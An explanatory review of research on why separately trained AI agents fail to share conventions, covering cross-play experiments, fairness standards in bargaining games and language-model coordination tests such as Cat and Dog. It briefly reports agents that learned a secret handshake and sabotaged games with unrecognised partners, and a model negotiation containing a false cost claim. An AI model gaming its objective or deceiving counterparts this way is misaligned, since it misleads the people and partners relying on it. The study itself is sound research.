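Hanabi players share a single score, so Other-Play was not designed for agents with conflicting interests. Its central idea can still be applied to Row and Column. The best rule that treats both sides alike is the one found earlier for identical agents, in which each agent chooses its own favourite half the time and receives 1.25 on average.

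This is also the average that self-play agents get in cross-play when their runs split evenly. In the running example, Other-Play would therefore lower the self-play score from 2.5 to 1.25 without improving cross-play. If each agent also learned from its own payoff instead of a shared one, the score would be slightly lower, at 1.2, because treating the sides alike keeps x + y at 1 and the agents would move to the saddle.

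The method works in the lever game because that game has a distinctive option to fall back on. A third convention, C, with the same payoff for both agents would provide one here. If that payoff were above 1.25, the best symmetric rule would choose C every time. If it were also below 2, the rule would still choose C, even though both agents would prefer either of the original matches.

### Learning to follow several conventions

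Another approach is to train an agent on many conventions so that it can adapt to whichever one its partner uses. This requires a way to tell whether two conventions are really different. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) counts two conventions as different if agents that follow them score badly together. Two teams in a cooking game may take different routes around the kitchen, but if their members can swap places without losing points, the routes don't count as different conventions. By this measure A and B are as different as they could be, since an agent from an A run and one from a B run earn nothing when paired.

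Some agents trained directly to score badly in cross-play learned a kind of secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an unusual place, and sabotaged the game if the partner didn't respond correctly. Their low scores therefore didn't reflect a real difference in convention. Sarkar and colleagues countered this by starting training episodes from situations that might have arisen in either self-play or cross-play, so that agents could no longer reliably tell whether the partner was a stranger.

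An agent that learns only from partners with fixed conventions becomes a follower. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that it will defer to a poor convention even when its partner could have switched to a better one. Their method trains agents in three stages:

1. Self-play produces a population of agents that each follow one convention. An algorithm groups them by how well they score with one another.
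2. A second population learns to adapt, but each member trains with only some of the conventions and so can follow only those.
3. The final agent trains with both populations. It has to find out what each partner can do, and guide it to the best convention they can both follow.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this in a twenty-round matching game, a task in which two agents must meet at one of six landmarks, and a simulated manufacturing task with five ways to make the product. The table shows normalised scores when every convention had a different value. It compares the version of ConventionPlay that groups agents by spectral clustering with the best of seven competing agents in each case.

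| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best competitor | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Landmarks | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Manufacturing | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

Across their experiments with conventions of unequal value, Sriraman and colleagues found that ConventionPlay gained 10–50 percent with adaptive partners and lost 0–5 percent with fixed ones. The loss comes from probing. When a partner was fixed on the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay tried other options for three to six rounds, while most competitors gave way within one to three. The large gap in the manufacturing task has a different cause: two adaptive agents can each wait for the other to commit, so neither does anything useful. This resembles the case in which Row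 and Column both give way, and it shows that flexibility on both sides doesn't guarantee a match.

In all these tasks, both agents get the same reward, so a convention that is better for one is better for the other. The same training would help less with Row and Column, because Row would probe for A and Column for B, each acting as if the other might soon give in. A ConventionPlay agent should still do well with a partner that can follow only one convention, since the agent eventually stops probing and adapts.

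### Runs that settle on the same convention

Separate training runs don't always diverge. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to drive in an unfamiliar city. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, then improves it by self-play on a map of the new city. It rewards the policy for reaching the destination and penalizes it for collisions and leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the policy from straying far from the original human-like driving.

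To check for private conventions, Wang and colleagues ran the self-play stage with five random seeds for each pair of cities and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting models. For each pair of cities, the table shows the stage of training with the highest self-play success rate.

| Transfer | Success in self-play | Success in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Singapore to Boston | 88.5% | 88.2% |
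| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 86.2% | 85.8% |

Cross-play was almost as good as self-play throughout. Five runs that each chose at random between two conventions would all agree only one time in sixteen, so the same result in three transfers is unlikely to be luck.

The environment probably contributed. The map includes the direction of traffic, so the cars never had to choose a side of the road by trial and error. Before the self-play stage, the policy from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, drove into oncoming traffic in Boston. But the cars had to learn more than which side to drive on. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map for the Boston policy, its success rate rose only from 42 to 44 percent.

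Wang and colleagues credit the shared human-like starting policy and the penalty for departing from it. In terms of the replicator equations, all five runs started well to one side of the dividing line, and the penalty helped keep them there. The researchers also trained a version without the human-like policy but report no cross-play results for it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the map from that of the starting policy.

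Two companies could use the same approach by starting Row and Column from a common policy that already favoured one convention. The company behind Column would have a reason to object if that convention were A, whereas neither side of the road is better for cars.

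## Agents trained on different standards of fairness

Since the companies behind Row and Column cannot both have their favourite convention, they could try to choose between the two fairly. Even if each company trains a fair-minded agent, the agents may still mismatch, because there is more than one reasonable standard of fairness. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call the cause normative disagreement, a difference over the principle for choosing among outcomes that all benefit both parties. Their paper makes the fullest direct use of the battle of the sexes to study separately trained agents. The results show how the failure happens, but the agents were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's systems would fail in this way.

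### When standards conflict

A welfare function scores an outcome by combining both players' payoffs. The utilitarian function adds them, and the egalitarian function takes the smaller. The Nash product multiplies the two players' gains over what each gets if they fail to agree, which is 0 in this game.

In the running example, agents trained on these standards have no reason to disagree. In both matches, the payoffs have a sum of 5, a minimum of 2 and a product of 6. Aumann's fair coin keeps the sum of the expected payoffs at 5 and raises their minimum to 2.5 and their product to 6.25. An agent trained on any of the three standards could accept the coin.

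Stastny and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric version. A match on A gives 4 to Row and 1 to Column, a match on B gives 2 to each, and a mismatch still gives both nothing. Row still prefers A and Column prefers B.

| | Row | Column | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on A | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Match on B | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

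A different option is now best under each standard. If the coin selects A with probability h, the product is (2 + 2h)(2 − h), which is highest at h = ½, so a biased coin would not improve it.

Agents with different standards of fairness can fail to coordinate even when neither is selfish. Suppose Row's developer trains it on the egalitarian standard and Column's developer trains it on the utilitarian one. Row follows B and Column follows A. Each gives up its own favourite because its standard requires it, and both get 0.

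Some disputes are easier to settle. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two matches, one paying Row 15 and Column 10, the other paying Row 1 and Column 11. Column prefers the second, but an impartial standard has to score 1, 11 the same as 11, 1, and both players do better with 15, 10 than with 11, 1. No such argument ranks 4, 1 against 2, 2.

The utilitarian and egalitarian standards disagree in this game only if a point for Row counts the same as a point for Column. Doubling all of Column's payoffs would change none of its choices, but the payoffs from matching would become (4, 2) and (2, 4), making the game symmetric again. Counting the points equally is reasonable if both companies measure payoffs in money, but harder to defend otherwise.

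Standards that don't depend on the units of payoff can also conflict. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most it could get. If a match on A pays Row 4 and Column 1, and a match on B pays each of them 2, both this solution and the Nash product select a fair coin flip between A and B. But suppose a match on B paid Row 3 instead of 2. Always following B would then maximize the Nash product, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have the agents follow A one time in three, so that each averaged five-sixths of its maximum. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) reports that the Nash solution tends to respond more strongly to one player's bargaining advantage than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does.

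The Nash product can leave a player worse off when there is more to share, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an option that nobody chose is removed. Two careful developers could therefore choose different solutions without either making a mistake.

### The learning methods and environments

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods that were known to produce cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

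An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff, treating its partner's policy as fixed. A learner using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) also estimates how changing its policy would alter its partner's next learning step, and how that would affect its own payoff. LOLA agents have no built-in welfare function, so any standard of fairness they appear to follow emerges from training.

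Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) starts from an explicit standard. The original version trains a cooperative policy to maximise the sum of payoffs and a second policy to punish the partner. The agent cooperates until it detects that the partner has departed from the cooperative policy, then punishes the partner for a time. Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policy maximise any welfare function. They trained some agents on the sum and others on an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. With a large enough penalty, a steady match on B scores higher than a steady match on A.

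They tested both methods in four environments.

| Environment | What the agents do | Do the standards conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect each round | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coloured coins on a grid. Any coin pays 1, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2 | No |
| Repeated asymmetric battle of the sexes | Match for 4, 1 or 2, 2 | Yes |
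| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Take shared coins by stepping on them together, or take private coins alone | Yes |

In the bargaining Coin Game, the agents maximise their total reward by always taking the shared coins, but one agent benefits more than the other. An inequity-averse standard lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a private coin without retaliation.

To compare results across environments, Stastny and colleagues needed a score that didn't favour one standard. For each welfare function w in the experiment, they calculated

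(w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (w(best outcome) − w(failure))

and kept the highest result. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, always matching on A scores 1 because it maximises the sum. Always matching on B also scores 1, because it maximises the inequity-averse function. Constant mismatch scores 0.

### Results in cross-play

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate training runs typically still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

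The published paper mostly presents these results as plots. An earlier working draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2021), gives average payoffs for the asymmetric battle of the sexes, based on 40 training runs.

| Pair of agents | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, same run | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
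| amTFT, both on the sum, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both on the sum, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Because a mismatch gives a payoff of 0, the average payoffs imply that LOLA agents matched in about 90 percent of rounds with the partner they trained with and about 45 percent with a partner from another run. Most runs had settled on always A, always B or alternation between them, so agents from different runs mismatched because their runs had happened to settle on different conventions, as in the symmetric game. The cross-play payoffs are close to those of the mixed equilibrium, which are 1.33 and 0.67 in this game, even though most LOLA agents had not learned to randomise.

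The amTFT results isolate the effect of the fairness standard. Agents with the same standard lost at most 0.10 when paired with an agent they had not trained with, while agents with different standards lost everything, regardless of which agent used which standard.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which training on the sum produced a pair of agents that matched on B. Keeping those runs would probably have made cross-play between agents trained on the sum look worse. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies. The researchers labelled the policies slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and pairs that mixed the two labels did little worse than the rest. The sharp fall in that environment therefore comes from amTFT.

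### Agents that can change standards

The original amTFT agents handled normative disagreement badly. In the battle of the sexes, they ignored mismatches because they did not count them as defection. In the bargaining Coin Game, they treated some of the partner's fair-minded moves as defection and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different standards depending on what has happened so far. Their version of amTFT has a list of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one:

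1. The agent picks a welfare function from its list, either at random or by preference, and starts to play by it.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its list.
3. If the partner's behaviour looks like defection instead, the agent punishes it as before.

Checking for a different standard first keeps the agent from punishing a partner that is only trying to be fair in another way.

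Suppose Row accepts only the sum, while Column accepts either standard and starts with the inequity-averse one. Row follows A and Column follows B, so they mismatch. Column recognises A as the choice that maximises the sum, so it draws a standard again. With even odds, Column needs two draws on average to reach the sum. The agents then match on A, and neither has a reason to change.

If the two lists share a standard, repeated draws will eventually bring the agents to it. If the lists do not overlap, every draw leaves the agents with different standards. In the battle of the sexes, Stastny and colleagues found coordination failure only in pairs of agents whose lists did not overlap.

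The bargaining Coin Game gave less tidy results. The table shows normalised scores in cross-play.

| First agent accepts | Second accepts the sum | Second accepts inequity-averse | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two inflexible agents with different standards score 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the standards swapped, probably because their roles are unequal. If the agent that gains more from shared coins follows the sum standard, it punishes its partner for taking private coins. If the disadvantaged agent follows the sum standard instead, it never takes a private coin, so its partner has no reason to punish it. If this explanation is right, different standards cause harm only when one agent takes more than the other's standard allows.

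In the bad arrangement, making the second agent flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first flexible raises it to 0.91. But when the first agent accepts only the sum, a flexible partner scores lower with it (0.69) than a partner that also accepts only the sum (0.82). This may be because an agent that starts with the wrong standard loses some time before it switches, though a gap of this size could also be noise.

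### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent follows whatever standard a rigid partner insists on. The working draft illustrates this with a protocol in which each agent announces, before play, the standards it accepts. If the agents accept any of the same standards, they pick one of those at random. Otherwise, each follows its default. In this table, a rigid Row accepts only the sum, which leads to A, and a rigid Column accepts only the inequity-averse standard, which leads to B.

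| | Column flexible | Column rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Row flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both agents are flexible, Row could gain 1 by becoming rigid and Column could gain 0.5 by doing the same, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium. The game is now chicken, in which each player wants the other to yield but both do worst if neither does. It has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In each, one agent is rigid and the other is flexible, and they match on A or B as in the original game.

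The option of being flexible still helps. In the equilibrium where the agents randomise, each is rigid one time in three, so they mismatch one time in nine. If they randomised directly between A and B, they would mismatch five times in nine and earn half as much. In a pure coordination game, an agent never loses anything by announcing that either option is acceptable.

Stastny and colleagues also give a general argument for the trade-off. Suppose Row's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which both agents follow A, and Column's belongs to one in which both follow B. When these agents play each other, Row cannot get more than 2 on average. If it could, Row would gain by switching to the same policy in the B equilibrium, so that would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, Column cannot get more than 1. The agents can do better only if at least one of them has a policy that does not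 belong to such an equilibrium, and a partner may then be able to exploit that agent. The limit applies even if the agents can communicate. Agents that respond to any departure with permanent punishment can do much worse, because each will treat the other's standard as a violation.

People who bargain with AI systems could come to exploit them. Participants in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) consistently proposed fair trades to one another, but the paper warns that people may reasonably start to demand more from language models once they learn that the models concede easily.

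The agents might also disagree about the random draw, since Row would like it weighted towards the sum and Column would like the reverse, so they would have to agree on the odds too. Economists have studied this kind of problem as meta-bargaining, in which each player names a bargaining solution and a fixed mechanism turns the two proposals into an outcome. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that a mechanism van Damme proposed in 1986 could produce outcomes that were not Pareto-optimal, and offered a modified version. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, let players name any solution and still obtained a justification for Nash's. These results show that disagreement about standards can sometimes be resolved, but both players have to accept the mechanism first.

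Developers could instead agree on a welfare function before training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* recommends making developers more aware of the problem and helping them reach agreements, perhaps to build a joint system. The working draft describes full coordination between developers on complex systems as doubtful, and calls for methods that get most of the benefit from a limited exchange of information.

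### Objections and later evidence

The experiments assumed that each agent knew its partner's payoffs. An amTFT agent needs this information even after training, to tell a partner with a different standard of fairness from one that is defecting. Without it, the agent can't tell whether a Column that follows B in the asymmetric game is egalitarian or selfish, or whether a Row that follows A is utilitarian or selfish. A flexible agent that assumes its partner is acting on a standard of fairness is then easy to exploit.

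Asking the partner which standard of fairness it follows may not help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 that contains a false claim about costs. In another, between two GPT-5.1 agents, one disputes the other's appeal to fairness. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model agents make value-based commitments to each other, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

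Private information can also prevent agreement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had a language-model supplier bargain with a purchaser over a price. When the supplier knew the purchaser's maximum price, it captured up to 68 percent of the available gain. When it knew only that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the rate of agreement fell almost to zero in one of the two price settings. They ran few trials, and the effect was not consistent across the two settings.

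Another objection is that the researchers chose the welfare functions and wrote the switching rule by hand, whereas a language model may not have a stable standard of fairness. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. People often minimise inequality, but the models rarely did so when they had to produce a division themselves. They more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share. When GPT-4o and Claude picked from a menu instead, they consistently favoured equality. These are old models, but the result suggests that a developer could misjudge its own agent's standard by asking in the wrong way.

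More recent models do not clearly maximise any of these welfare functions when they negotiate. In the 160 trading tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Claude reached an outcome at or near the efficient limit 21.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 14.5 percent. Each reached an outcome that was also reasonably equal only about 8 percent of the time. Two such agents could fail to coordinate on a fair outcome even if their developers had the same standard in mind.

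Another limitation is that Stastny and colleagues used lookup tables and small neural networks, some with a memory of only 16 units. Later studies use language models, but the closest ones also address a different question.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, including 141 based on the battle of the sexes. The models made matching choices in 47 percent of those 141. But the benchmark contains only symmetric games, and the sum, the minimum and the Nash product of the players' payoffs favour the same outcomes in every battle-of-the-sexes scenario. The benchmark therefore measures how often models fail to match, but does not test whether different standards of fairness cause the failures.

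In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargain over road use on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. Each side has either a fair or an aggressive objective, with 135 trials of each combination.

| Objectives | Agreements | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both fair | 99% | 1.10 |
| Only automated vehicles fair | 84% | 1.77 |
| Only human-driven vehicles fair | 55% | 2.82 |
| Both aggressive | 32% | 3.77 |

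As in the bargaining Coin Game, it matters which side has which objective. But the experiment compares fairness with aggression, so it cannot show what happens when both agents try to be fair by different standards.

An experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer. Three agents with prompts representing East Asian, South Asian religious and modern Western values had ten rounds to plan a festival together. One wanted a large performance at midday, for example, while another required complete silence then. A fourth agent summarised each round and scored their progress towards agreement out of 10. Of three runs without mediation, only one reached the threshold of 8, and only intermittently. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, the scores in all three runs rose quickly and stayed above 8.

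The mediator scored its own work, and each condition had only three runs. The norms also came from prompts, which are easier to set aside than habits from training. But unlike amTFT, the mediator suggested plans that none of the agents had started with, such as moving the performance and keeping part of the midday silence, rather than asking them to adopt one another's standards. Row and Column have no such third option in the asymmetric game.

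## Language-model agents meeting without prior agreement

So far, the labels A and B have had no meaning. Real conventions have names, documentation and users, and an agent built on a language model can read about them. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same public text. If that text makes A seem the obvious choice to both agents, they could match at their first meeting without any agreement between their developers. The shared text would then provide what Schelling called a focal point, which the bare game lacks. Recent experiments suggest that this works in some tasks but fails in others, including some very simple ones.

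### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models, offers the broadest evidence of similarity between models. It reports that models from different developers often gave very similar answers to 100 open-ended requests, sometimes sharing long stretches of wording.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this means. The original study treated two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. But 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity may remain, but the re-evaluation leaves that question open. Coordination is also a stricter test, because two agents lose the job if they choose different formats, whereas two metaphors about time can be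 much alike without being identical.

An action's label can affect a model's choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in some conditions models put extra probability on an action called A, wherever it appeared in the list. In the running example, this bias would favour Row just because of how the conventions are named. Experimenters usually try to remove such effects. For example, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) draws neutral letter pairs such as J and F at random and shuffles the order of the options every round. This is reasonable for studying responses to payoffs, but it also removes most of what could serve as a focal point.

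### Matching with a stranger

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) kept the meaningful names. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from an experiment that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants simply picked an option in one version of each question, guessed what a partner would pick in another, and in a third earned points only if both partners chose the same option. Aharon and colleagues asked each model each question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options.

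The score is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choices score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

| City and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, try to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
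| Nottingham, try to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When nobody was trying to match, the models agreed with one another far more than people did. People improved a great deal when they tried to match, but the models gained at most 0.3. This suggests to me that the models matched mostly because they had the same habits, and only slightly because they considered what a partner would do.

Each model column in the table covers one model family from one developer. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three developers, people clearly outscored the models on the Nottingham questions that required matching or guessing. The pooled result is more relevant to Row and Column, which come from different companies.

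People and models answered some questions differently. People who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. People favoured Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. People chose to win money, but the models more often chose to win chocolate. Many models chose 1979 from a list of five years because it was the only prime number.

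Taking the first option works only if both agents see the same list in the same order, and separately built agents could easily receive their options in different orders. In the pure coordination scenarios of GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average. For some of the stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it fell by only 3 to 6 points.

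A suitable instruction can create a focal point. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, nearly all chose Saturday night, and the score on that question reached 4.74. When the researchers instead recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They matched one another about as well on Ontario as people did on Florida, but a model following this recommendation would usually have failed to match a person. In a mixed sample of people and GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreement on the Nottingham matching questions was 0.87 lower than among people alone.

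Longer reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B. It often produced an elaborate justification and then chose the first option anyway.

### Cat and Dog

These questions offer no safe alternative, so they cannot show whether a model notices that it shares no convention with its partner. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each equally likely. Bob is behind a wall and has to work out which animal she sees. Alice moves once, then Bob does, and they share every reward.

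| Player | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Quit, which ends the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Quit | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess the animal correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

Alice and Bob would earn 10 every time if they both used a lit bulb to mean "cat" and an unlit one to mean "dog", or the reverse, but they have never agreed on which convention to use.

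Suppose Alice uses the light, and Bob reads it as she intends with probability p. If Bob guesses, the expected reward is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This is 0 if Bob is equally likely to read the light either way. Removing the wall deducts 5 but lets Bob earn 10 for certain, for a net reward of 5, so using the light is better only if p is above ¾. If Bob is cautious and cannot interpret the light, he would quit for 0.5, which is less than Alice could have had by quitting immediately.

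Hayler and colleagues told the models to aim to coordinate well with partners that had been developed independently. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither reading of the light was inherently better, but chose "light on" for a cat as the usual one. GPT-5.2 described the opposite reading as the natural convention and guessed dog, without considering quitting. Gemini 3 Pro used its reading consistently, so it coordinated well with copies of itself and poorly with other models.

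Some models did not even have a usable code. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, and two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always did.

Cat and Dog was one of nine tasks that GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each played with a copy of itself. Both models failed often on seven of the tasks, at rates from 4 to 53 percent, while Hayler and colleagues wanted rates close to zero. The exceptions were passing each other in a narrow tunnel and learning over ten rounds to pull the same lever. Because both players were the same model, differences between developers cannot explain these failures.

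### Copies, newer models and longer reasoning

An agent seems to benefit from knowing that its partner is an exact copy. If it consistently reads a lit bulb as "cat", it can expect the copy to do the same, and the light becomes worth 10. When Hayler and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the same model was playing both roles, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5 percent of the time, down from about 75 percent. Instead it turned on the light for both animals, which made the signal useless even to a copy. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also removed the wall less often, and as Bob they guessed more and quit less.

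The information that should have made coordination easier made the models more confident without giving them a consistent code. Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak reasoning about how a partner will interpret a signal and partly to not recognising that no shared convention exists, but they could not separate the two causes.

Newer models gave mixed results. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

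| Model playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, Claude Opus 5 most of all. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average reward from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often invented a shared convention when it reasoned longer. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts its performance in this game, and results for one model may not carry over to its successor.

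### When descriptions help and when they mislead

Models from different developers coordinated well in another of Hayler and colleagues' games, Hint-Guess. Two players hold cards, and each card has two features. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and must show one of its own cards as a hint. Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI nearly always gave the hint a person would give. Even in the hardest type of game, their partners found the target 92 percent of the time.

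I think the difference is that a hint can resemble its target. Ordinary habits of communication give both players a reason to connect one card with another, and models can learn those habits from human text. A lit bulb is no more like a cat than a dog, so human text gives no good reason to prefer either reading.

An arbitrary order can sometimes be enough for agents to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that would play for them. In one card game, two opposite codes could each earn 10 and a safe option earned 8. Programs by models from different developers averaged 9.53, largely because they paired the letters A and C with the cards 1 and 2, in that order. Other-Play, the training method that discards labels, would have led to the safe option and a score of 8. But in a version of the game where only the reverse pairing could always earn 10, the tendency to pair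 alphabetically conflicted with the better code, and the average fell to 6.48.

In Cat and Dog, the programs disagreed about the natural order. Some listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used a lit bulb for a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which gave the opposite code. Translation can also change the order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

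Familiarity with human conventions can also lead agents to miscoordinate. In a simplified version of Hanabi, GPT-5.2 assumed that its partner, Gemini 3 Pro, would follow experienced players' custom of giving hints only about cards worth playing. Gemini 3 Pro had not done so, and GPT-5.2 played a useless card, which ended the game with a score of 0.

### A shared text of coordination principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of principles that developers agree to put in their agents' instructions. Under their handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To check, it asks whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether two symmetric players could swap the roles it assumes. In Cat and Dog, both readings of the light fail this test, so the remaining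 option is to remove the wall.

The table compares average shared rewards with and without the text.

| Test | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, all pairings of models from four developers | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Cat and Dog, programs in self-play | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Cat and Dog, programs from different developers | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Card game with a safe option, programs from different developers | 9.53 | 7.10 |
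| Ten-round signalling game, GPT-5.2 with a copy | 82.7 | 50.0 |

Each pairing in the top row played only five games, but with the text every pairing scored exactly 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games helped much less reliably. The text lowered the failure rate in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped the programs little except in Cat and Dog and one other game.

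The bottom two rows show the drawback of caution. In the card game, the text discouraged the programs from using a code they already shared. In the ten-round game, the players could have established a code early and used it for the rest of the game, but they gave up some of their payoff for the safe option every time. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and regard it as better than relying on codes that fail badly.

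They also automated the search for better wording. GPT-5.4 proposed revisions, and the search kept those that improved how programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast performed in two games. The final text is about a third as long as the handwritten one and recommends actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It outperformed the handwritten version when Grok 4.1 Fast played directly, and produced modest gains for programs from different developers.

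The method requires developers to agree in advance to adopt the same principles, but they do not have to settle what the light means or even know which games their agents will play. In Cat and Dog, the result can depend mostly on one agent. If Alice removes the wall, any competent Bob can earn the pair 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall without the text and scored 5 with every partner.

Row has no comparable action, because neither A nor B guarantees it anything. The handwritten text would not help Row choose either, because it would rule out both "Row gets its way" and "Column gets its way" as role assignments that the agents could swap. Adding "when in doubt, use A" would solve the problem, but Column's developer would have a reason to refuse. In Cat and Dog, by contrast, no developer loses by accepting either the principles or a particular code.

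### What a conflict of interest adds

Cat and Dog is fully cooperative. Alice and Bob receive the same reward and have no reason to prefer one code to the other, yet their codes often don't match. Agents can therefore fail to coordinate without a conflict of interest, and a mismatch between two companies' agents is not in itself evidence that either company is holding out for its own convention. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) gives another example without conflict, in which groups of language models kept changing their guesses over many rounds while groups of people settled down.

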